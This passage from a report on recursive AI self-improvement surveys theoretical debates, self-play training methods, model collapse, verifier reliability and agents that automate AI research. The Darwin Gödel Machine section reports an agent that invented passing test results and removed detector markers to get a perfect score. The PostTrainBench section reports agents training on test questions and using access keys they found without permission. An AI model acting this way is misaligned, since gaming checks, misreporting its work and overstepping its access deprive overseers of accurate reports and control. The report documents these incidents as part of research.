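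Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In three days, without using human games, the program taught itself to play Go far better than people. Language models look more like what Hanson had in mind, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But Lambert sees two or three companies pulling ahead with the best models, which is more concentrated than the economy-wide change Hanson described.

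### Salvaggio on loops without outside variety

Salvaggio doubts that a system can keep improving by using signals it produces itself. He notes that much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. He accepts that these gains are real but argues that they don't show progress in the other abilities a self-improving system would need, such as choosing a new line of research when the old one fails. He cites a study in which agents left alone with research questions kept following approaches that had stopped working.

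He adds that the loop needs a source of variety to avoid converging on its own habits. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a program that makes other programs faster and can also work on its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and soon have nothing left to change. Similarly, theoretical work in the survey by Chen and colleagues indicates that a closed loop degenerates if it receives no outside evidence, according to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary (2026).

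Training on model output can make later models worse, so developers usually bring in data from outside the loop. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, the problem arises mostly when one model trains on its own unfiltered text, and developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several different models and filtering strictly. AI companies also buy thousands of simulated work tasks that human experts have helped design. invertedpassion puts the size of that industry at $10 billion and says AI agents increasingly help with the work, including interviewing the experts.

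This answer keeps rapid improvement possible, but Salvaggio is still partly right. He says that variety can be supplied, and his argument is strong only against a sealed loop. The software-repairing agent gets variety from customers' machines, but only as fast as those machines fail, and it still has to recognize when a surprising failure calls for a new approach.

### Chollet on intelligence and its environment

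François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay on "the impossibility of intelligence explosion" that intelligence is always specific to some situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a week, and a child who grows up without other people doesn't develop normal human abilities. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while every other machine stays the same.

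Chollet also thinks science is already improving itself recursively. It produces computers and the internet, which help scientists do more science. But he sees roughly linear progress, even though the number of people and the amount of equipment have grown exponentially. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he compares this to a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates, but whose top speed is still limited by air resistance. He calls this an intuition and says he isn't trying to prove anything.

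Yudkowsky accepts in his reply that a mind needs experience of its environment, but he questions how much. He argues that needing three days to learn to use an octopus's body would hardly hold an AI back. People function on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because it has enough in common with Earth. He also imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but still have to wait for their computers. Scientific progress might then be 50 times faster instead of 1,000, which would still be a large speedup.

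Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that if every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would not help you predict the next toss. In the real world, you would conclude that the coin is probably biased. A method that learns from patterns can therefore beat chance across the problems people face, even though it would be useless in a universe without patterns.

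Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about what is possible. Chollet's examples of AI, such as programs that only played Go or classified pictures, are also out of date. His evidence from the record of science is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent progress has been linear, and mostly blames the way people organize research. That may be right, but he offers little evidence for it. Automated research would produce its own growing workforce, which human science never did.

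### Thorstad on the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that a self-improving system would then become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one version of Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9, and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim this large needs very strong evidence. He points to a 1960 study that extended the trend in world population and arrived at an infinite number of people in 2026.

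Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the curve to bend:

- Good ideas get harder to find. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- A single slow step, such as building a chip factory, can hold up the whole process.
- Chips run into physical limits, including overheating and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.
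- Exponential growth in compute has brought at best linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting.

Thorstad also criticizes the other side's evidence. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that the comparison covers only one moment, at the very start of a field, when discoveries were easiest. He disputes Bostrom's assumption that computing had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the doublings continued only because companies spent far more on research.

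The point about linear gains is weaker than it looks, because whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so when a rating rises steadily, those odds rise exponentially.

Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find is more serious. Believers in a runaway expect the AI workforce to grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty, which Thorstad notes is already included in some of their models. He replies that even a small rise in difficulty becomes large when repeated over many rounds. Philosophical argument can't settle whether the workforce or the difficulty grows faster.

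### What the mathematical limits rule out

Yampolskiy collects the theoretical arguments against unlimited self-improvement. He leaves open whether the process could run in an isolated system or would need the internet, people or other AI agents. That question matters because several of the results below apply only to isolated programs or only when certainty is required.

**Physical limits.** A finite amount of matter and energy can do only a finite amount of computing, which rules out infinite intelligence. Yampolskiy says that today's machines are obviously far from this limit.

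By Rice's theorem, no program can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it behaves in a certain way. An AI therefore can't have a perfect test for picking out better successors from all possible programs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) likewise proves that no general method can always tell whether a self-modification is an improvement. An agent can still test a particular successor on a thousand software faults and get good evidence, though not certainty, about whether it is better.

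**Löb's theorem** implies that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. This is a problem for an AI that uses the same system as its successor and must prove the successor's reasoning sound before switching to it. It doesn't stop an AI that relies on experiments, as developers do today.

**Mahoney's bound.** Matt Mahoney, whose proof Yampolskiy reports, considered a program P₁ that writes P₂, which writes P₃, and so on, with no outside input. Write K(P) for the length in bits of the shortest description from which a computer could produce P. Anyone who has P₁ and the number n can recreate Pₙ by running the sequence, so, apart from small terms,

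K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n

After a million rounds of self-improvement, the latest program can contain only about 20 bits more information than the first. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge. He is right about knowledge of the outside world, but one report from a customer would add far more than 20 bits. The bound also leaves out computing time. AlphaGo Zero started with little more than the rules of Go and a training program, so a short description can produce great skill if the computer runs for long enough.

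A system that tried to simulate itself completely would need all its memory for the simulation and have none left for the result. However, Zhang and colleagues show that a program can contain a full description of its own code and run it in a simulated machine, given enough time and memory. The software-repairing agent doesn't need to do this, because it can train a copy and see how the copy performs.

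**The argument from contradiction.** Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. Yampolskiy argues that the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. In that sense, no program exceeds its own abilities. But the argument treats what a system can do today as the same as what it could do after years of improvement, and recursive self-improvement is about the difference between the two.

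*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that a program can't make an uncomputable problem computable by rewriting itself, even if it also rewrites the part that does the rewriting. The proof allows unlimited time and memory, so it sets no limit on speed or practical usefulness.

Lu also gives an example of how outside information helps. A learner is trying to find a hidden rule about binary numbers, and a teacher tells it that 3 (011) gives 0, while 5 (101) and 6 (110) give 1. One rule that fits is "1 if exactly one of the last two digits is 1". Another is "1 if the first digit is 1". The learner can't work out which rule is right from those three answers alone. Asking the teacher about 1 (001) settles it, because the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 0. An agent that can run experiments can ask that question, which an isolated program has no way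 to do.

### Where the three positions part

The table compares the two sceptical positions with the runaway view on the six points that divide them. The last column combines the views of several writers, who would not all accept every entry.

| Point in dispute | The loop runs away | Friction prevents a runaway | A closed loop is the wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | AI can produce and check most of what it needs | AI produces useful data, but experiments take time and compute | Improvement stalls without fresh information from outside |
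| Research | AI will also choose the problems and judge the results | AI takes over measurable tasks first, and judgement remains scarce | Research depends on tools, institutions and surroundings as well as on minds |
| Compute | Better software can go a long way on a fixed stock of chips | Progress soon depends on getting more chips | Factories, energy and materials belong in the model from the start |
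| Compounding | Each round speeds up the next through many doublings | Gains add up steadily, or accelerate along with the whole economy | Growth bends as ideas get harder to find and new bottlenecks appear |
| Transfer to real work | Higher scores reflect abilities that carry over to new tasks | Scores run ahead of usefulness, and AI spreads through the economy job by job | Skill at checkable tasks needn't carry over to other situations |
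| Control | One project could gain a decisive lead before anyone can correct its AI's goals | People still control the budgets, though narrow abilities could do harm early | A sudden takeover is less likely, but unnoticed errors could build up from one version to the next |

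## Whether a model can supply its own training data

A model can produce useful training data for itself if something reliable checks its answers. Several systems have improved this way without any tasks or answers written by people. In most of them, the gains shrink or reverse after a few rounds. Practice alone also can't teach a model facts about the world that it never had.

### How practice becomes training data

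The software-repairing agent trains on planted faults by the usual method. The model proposes a task and writes many answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A verifier keeps the answers that pass its check, and the model trains on them before the next round.

A model can learn from its own output in this way because being right occasionally is much easier than being right every time. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time and makes eight independent attempts at each one. The chance that all eight fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 94%. If the verifier can identify a right answer, the model gets a correct example for nearly every problem, even though most of its attempts are wrong.

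Real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose one accepts every right answer and also 10% of the wrong ones. If a model gets 30% of 1,000 attempts right, the verifier accepts 300 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so 81% of the accepted answers are right. If the model gets only 5% right, the verifier accepts 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so only about 34% of the accepted answers are right.

| Success rate | At least one right answer in eight | Accepted answers that are right, if 10% of wrong ones pass | The same, if 1% of wrong ones pass |
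|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 81% | 98% |
| 5% | 34% | 34% | 84% |
| 1% | 8% | 9% | 50% |

A verifier that works well on moderately hard tasks can therefore fail on the hardest ones, which a self-improving system most needs to learn from.

### Early versions

When AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself in 2017, the rules of Go determined the winner of each game, but most questions have no such rules for judging an answer. STaR, a 2022 method for language models, started from questions with known answers. The model wrote out its reasoning, trained on the reasoning that led to the right answer, and repeated the process. Chen and colleagues point out that filtering by the final answer also lets through lucky guesses with bad reasoning.

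Self-rewarding language models, from 2024, also judged their own answers. This removed the need for an answer key, but a model that is confidently wrong will tend to reward its own mistakes.

### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single language model both write programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle consists of a short program, an input and the output that the program produces. The model has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A Python interpreter checks the answers by running the code.

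The training program rewards the model for setting puzzles that it can only just solve. If it solves a puzzle in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the reward for setting that puzzle is

1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1.

The model earns a reward of 0.875 for setting a puzzle that it solves once in eight attempts, 0.125 for one that it solves seven times, and nothing for one that it never solves. As the model improves, it has to set harder puzzles to earn the same reward. Its only starting example was a program that returns its input unchanged.

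The best-known result comes from a 7-billion-parameter programming model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected, scored 48.6. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The smallest seemed to level off on tests that resembled its training tasks, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

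The name is a little misleading, because the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code before it set its first puzzle. Much of the gain may have come from bringing out abilities it already had. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, but a Qwen2.5 model of the same size that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions scored 37.0.

### R-Zero and its successors

R-Zero works without an outside verifier. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a fraction *p* of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

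1 − 2 |*p* − ½|

This is highest when five of the ten answers agree. The Solver then trains on the questions where three to seven agree. But the majority answer is least reliable on these questions. If the Solver makes the same mistake in half its attempts, training reinforces that mistake.

A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first round and reached 49.1 in the third, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round. Larger models began to decline later, but every model that the team followed to a fourth round ended below its peak.

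In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found part of the cause. R-Zero penalizes the Challenger for repeating the same wording within a batch, so the Challenger learns to write the same problem in different words. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits becomes one about cars and wheels with the same solution. The R-Diverse system translates each question into a short program, compares the programs instead of the wording, and stores questions from earlier rounds. With this change, the same 4-billion-parameter model improved for five rounds and reached 52.6. It gained about 2.7 points a round in the first three rounds and about 1 point a round in the last two, so progress was still slowing.

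Other systems use the model's failures to decide what it should practise. DiagEvo, described in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), records the causes of recurring errors and writes new questions about them. SSR, covered in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), has one model alternate between planting bugs in software and fixing them. The software-repairing agent trains in nearly the same way.

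### A perfect verifier isn't enough

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested self-play with the strictest kind of verifier. Their models wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A Solver worked on 3,323 problems from an existing collection, and for each unsolved problem a Conjecturer wrote an easier, related one for practice.

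The Conjecturer still learned to earn rewards by writing long statements joined by "or", which were hard enough to qualify but taught the Solver little. Eventually, more than 80% of its problems had this form, compared with less than 10% of the original problems. Lean could check the proofs but not whether the problems were worth solving, so Bailey and colleagues added a Guide, a third copy of the model that scores each practice problem for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved one.

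After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter system had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model could solve with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the smaller system because it had practised on those problems. The system with the Guide also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, which is better evidence.

But the team's fitted curves still level off, at 67.1% of the problems solved with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The Guide didn't learn during these runs, and Bailey and colleagues think it would have to for the system to solve the hardest problems.

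Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show that a ceiling isn't inevitable. They treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected, a system that moves from proved theorems to their neighbours can increase the number of proved theorems exponentially. This result depends on assumptions about how well the prover learns, which a real system can fail to meet, for example by drifting towards artificially complicated theorems.

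### SEAL and data made from text

Puzzles can improve reasoning, but a model also needs to learn facts. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it, and trains on those notes. The model then answers questions without seeing the passage. If its answers improve, the training program makes the model more likely to write similar notes in future. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model learning one passage at a time.

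| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before it practised writing them | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after two rounds of practice | 47.0% |

Further rounds added less and less. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. The method is also slow because scoring a set of notes requires training on them and testing the result. Each set takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 250 sets in one round take two to three hours if they run one after another.

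In a second experiment, SEAL chose how a small model should train on visual puzzles. Its choices led to the right answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before practice. However, the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected to be solvable, and a human-designed method solved them all.

SEAL controls what the notes contain and, in some tasks, settings such as how long to train. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle write any program to change itself, but that this would be much harder to test. SEAL also needs outside sources to supply the passages and the questions used to score its notes.

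In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) applied a similar idea to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A model generated extra text from a fixed stock of human writing and improved its basic abilities by training on that extra text, without help from a stronger model.

### Starting without human data

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes the most radical experiment. It starts with two networks whose parameters are random. One writes short programs, and the other learns to predict what those programs print. The first network earns a reward when its program's output would push the second further in the direction it has recently been learning. Rewarding difficulty instead would fail, because random noise is very hard to predict and teaches nothing.

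The second network never trained on text, pictures or sound made by people, but it got steadily better at predicting all three as the researchers used more compute. It also learned to reverse a string of characters after seeing a few examples. Drawing programs at random from the same language worked much less well.

Cowsik and colleagues explain this by distinguishing general patterns, such as copying and nesting, from facts about a particular world. More self-play can teach a model the patterns, but not facts such as who won an election. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would help a leading model. Still, the result is strong evidence that some of what a model learns from human data can come from compute alone.

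### Model collapse

When models train on other models' output, rare material can disappear, which is known as model collapse. A simple example is to draw *n* numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, draw *n* numbers from that curve, and repeat.

The standard maximum-likelihood fit measures spread around the sample's own average. A sample always lies a little closer to its own average than to the true one, so the fit slightly underestimates the spread. If the true variance is σ², the expected estimate is

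(1 − 1/*n*) σ²

The expected variance falls by the same fraction in each generation. With 100 numbers per generation, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original after 100 generations, or about 37%. A typical run ends lower, at around 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average. With 10,000 numbers per generation, the expected variance falls by only 1% over 100 generations.

The total loss stays small if each generation adds its numbers to the pile instead of replacing the old ones. The loss at the *j*th fit is then 1/(*nj*²), which shrinks so quickly that the total never exceeds about 1.6% when *n* is 100. The loss shrinks because the original numbers stay in the pile and each new batch has less influence on the fit than the last.

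Keeping the old data preserves what the model could already do but adds nothing new. A verifier can add information about which outputs are right. In the example of the model that succeeds 5% of the time and the verifier that passes 10% of wrong answers, suppose that after each round the model exactly reproduces the mix of answers it trained on. If the verifier's mistakes are random, the success rate rises to 34%, then 84%, then 98%. If the verifier passes the same wrong answers every time, the rate rises to 34% and stays there, because the only wrong answers left are the ones it can't detect. R-Zero's majority vote is likely to make this second kind of mistake.

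Training can be unstable even with a good verifier. Chen and colleagues describe a model that trained on code a computer could reliably check. Its success rate climbed and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero.

### Ranking the verifiers

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by how far a system can trust them:

| Verifier | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Can't tell whether a statement is worth proving | Bailey and colleagues |
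| Running the code or its tests | Tests can miss errors, and a model may learn to exploit them | Zhao and colleagues |
| A judge, usually another model | Is limited by its own ability, and a model may learn to please it | The Guide used by Bailey and colleagues |
| The model's own confidence or agreement with itself | Rewards confident mistakes | Huang and colleagues |

The verifiers become less reliable from top to bottom but can handle more tasks, since few tasks have a formal proof, while a model can give an opinion on anything.

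Chen and colleagues observe that systems with better verifiers have generally improved more, though they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. R-Zero is a partial exception. It scored 49.1 in mathematics, while Absolute Zero, which started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and has a much better verifier but practised on code, scored 46.4. A weak verifier evidently doesn't prevent a large early gain, but the verifier's quality may matter more for how long the gains last.

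Even one outside check can help. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, models criticized and rewrote their own work ten times. The amount that changed from one version to the next fell by 55%, and the models were mostly rephrasing. Adding a single verification step in the third round led the models to make larger changes again.

An agent that sets its own tasks will often have to write the tests too. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system for generating such tests. Its tests agreed with a benchmark's official verdicts more often than tests from seven simpler systems did. When they were wrong, they mostly rejected correct solutions, which is usually safer than accepting incorrect ones. If 5% of a model's attempts are right, a strict verifier that rejects half the right answers and passes only 1% of the wrong ones would make 72% of the accepted answers right, compared with 34% for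 the lenient verifier. However, the model would need twice as many attempts to collect the same number of right answers, and it may never learn an unusual method that the tests reject.

### Data from outside

An agent can get information it doesn't already have by collecting it from the web, serving customers or running experiments.

The web is the cheapest source of training data, but its supply of unused human text is running out. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that leading models will have trained on all public human text by 2028. New pages will keep appearing, although many will contain text written by AI. A model can also get more out of each page. In DARC, another system covered by *Learning What to Practice*, a teacher and a student have the same parameters, but only the teacher is given the source document. The teacher can therefore give better answers than the student,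 even though it is no more capable.

Working for customers gives the software-repairing agent varied tasks and shows whether its repairs last. This feedback is slow and sometimes misleading, since a fault may return months later or disappear for some other reason. Customers will also mostly bring the kinds of work that the agent already does well, so it could end up with little data about its weaknesses.

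Experiments let a model choose what to find out. Genewein and colleagues think that data from a model's own actions, in simulations and in the real world, might overcome a shortage of good training data. Simulations can run as fast as the available chips allow, but they contain only what their designers put in. Real-world experiments don't have that limit, but the processes they study can't be sped up. If a fault takes ten hours to appear, 1,000 machines can produce 1,000 results in ten hours, but ten experiments that each depend on the last will still take 100 hours. With robots, checking the results is also expensive and unreliable, a problem that AI research mostly avoids because its experiments run on computers.

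### What would settle the question

A practical system can use outside data, so the important question is how much it needs. Chen and colleagues found in July 2026 that nobody had established the amount.

A developer could measure how much new outside data models need to improve themselves over several generations. It would give each model the same compute and let it generate unlimited practice material, while varying the amount of new outside data. It would record how much of that data each model needed to produce a successor that did better by a fixed amount on new tasks, written and marked by people with no part in the training. If the amount fell with each generation until a model needed almost none, the need for outside data would not prevent models from improving on their own. If it stayed the same or rose, self-improvement could go no faster than new information arrived from outside,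 however much practice material the models generated.

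## Whether an AI can design and run its own training

AI agents can already do most of the work of a training run if people give them a goal and a way to measure progress. They do much worse when they have to decide what is worth trying and whether the result is good. Their judgment on these questions is improving in some respects but not in others.

### Scaffolding, parameters and training method

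The software-repair agent could start by changing its scaffolding, for example by giving itself a tool that runs a program overnight and records its memory use. It could try the tool for a few days and delete it if it didn't help.

Retraining its parameters would cost more chip time and might damage skills that the new data don't cover.

The agent could also change the training method, such as the rule that sets the difficulty of its practice problems. Every later version would benefit from a better method, but such a change is the hardest to test because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

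### The Gödel machine

Any of these changes could make the agent worse. To prevent this, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003) a program that rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its surroundings and the goal it should pursue. The goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Part of the program searches for proofs. It may switch to a new program only when it has proved that

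expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later. A proof therefore shows both that the new program is an improvement and that waiting for a better one isn't worthwhile. This is why Schmidhuber called each rewrite globally optimal, although the guarantee depends on how accurate the axioms are.

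Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits such a machine in principle, because some useful rewrites may have no proof. The practical difficulty is much greater. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to a real AI system cannot be proved to help. A new testing tool might help a coding agent on one project and hinder it on another, depending on how its language model responds. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

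### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents. The archive starts with one simple agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The system then repeats five steps.

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
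2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The most promising agents attempt another 140.
5. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. A separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit a few lines of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

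The evolved agent still outperformed the original when the researchers replaced the language model with a newer one, solving 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks compared with 19%.

The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification, so improved agents never improved others. Its scores rose early and then levelled off. This result is some of the best direct evidence for recursion at a small scale, since it suggests that the better agents were also better at making improvements. In another version, the system kept only its latest agent, and one bad change made later progress harder. The full system could recover from such setbacks, and its best agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

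The model's parameters and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed throughout. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two other systems that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, Gödel Agent from 2024 and the more recent Hyperagents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants do. These are still changes to scaffolding, so the underlying model limits what they can achieve.

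### An agent that disabled its own test

Replacing proof with testing works only if the system can't tamper with the test. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when their language model was given a very long text, it sometimes described using a tool it hadn't used. One log listed six tests as run and passed, though the model had run none of them.

The team then had the Darwin Gödel Machine try to fix this fault. The researchers added special markers to the record whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool instead of using one. A perfect score was 2.

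One agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the problem. Another reached 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from its records, although it had been instructed not to change them. This left the detector with nothing to find, while the model could keep inventing test results. The team had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and it saw more cheating of this kind when it left the code visible.

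### Improving a training script

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the same cycle of changing and testing to training code. In autoresearch, which he released in March 2026, an agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks a single measure of quality. It keeps the edit if the measure improves and otherwise undoes it.

*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that about 20 of an agent's roughly 700 edits were kept. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, and they also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Each kept edit saved only about 0.6% on average, but the agent can run without breaks, so 700 five-minute runs take only about 58 hours.

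Autoresearch doesn't improve the agent itself. To produce a better agent, someone would have to use the edits to train its successor, and the edits would have to keep working in a model thousands of times larger.

Anthropic gives each of its new models a similar task. The model receives code that trains a small network and must make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

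The 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Leading developers have already optimized their own code, so an AI has much less left to improve. The comparison between models is more informative. On this task, AI went from slightly below a skilled person's result to far above it in 11 months.

### Agents that train other models

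An agent that speeds up a training script doesn't have to decide what the model should learn. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can make that decision for post-training, the stage that turns a network that only continues text into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, a target test and 10 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. It must find or make the data, choose a training method and run the training. The full benchmark combines four base models with seven tests, on subjects from competition mathematics to medical advice.

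In March 2026 the models that the best agent trained averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the assistants that the base models' developers had made. The developers had far more time and compute, but their assistants had to do well at many kinds of task, while the agent could concentrate on one test. On a test of calling software functions correctly, an agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to score 89%, higher than Google's own version.

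Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished assistant instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission.

Researchers have since raised scores on this benchmark by giving agents more structure. AutoTrainess, for example, provides set procedures that incorporate human training expertise, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), so part of its gain comes from people. The more recursive approach in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) is to generate many post-training tasks, record agents working on them, and train a model on the records so that it gets better at training models.

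Companies are also starting to use agents for this work. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company's 81-page technical report on the models doesn't mention this.

### Research towards a score that people chose

In April 2026 Anthropic gave agents a more open problem: how can a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one? The weak model's own performance sets a floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers sets a ceiling. The result is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

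(score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in a week. The agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, recovered 97%. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, those results would be scores of about 64.6 and 79.4.

The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, while two people working full time for a week put in about 80, though the agents' compute cost only about $18,000. More importantly, the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

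*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten faults in how models behave, such as deceiving people or agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the results on tests whose questions the agents never saw, and rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

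The best method reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents didn't know about. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unequal because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

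In a second comparison, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so once people had defined the score, their advice on how to raise it made no measurable difference.

The agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from these attempts.

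The same project includes an experiment closer to an AI training its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples. But it could change only the data. People had set the training method and the audit, and had already given the early version some training in good behaviour.

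### Research questions without a score

Many research questions don't come with a score. Kirgis and colleagues took two such questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was whether adjusting a language model's parameters could separate and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that would warn when a certain kind of model, designed for tables of data, was becoming inaccurate on new data.

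An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and extra money for chips. It couldn't look up the findings, because they weren't public. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty chip set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Their first ideas even resembled the authors' own, but the agents went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty.

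The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then argued that detectors of this kind couldn't beat simpler ones. One of the authors called this conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent went back to look for another approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

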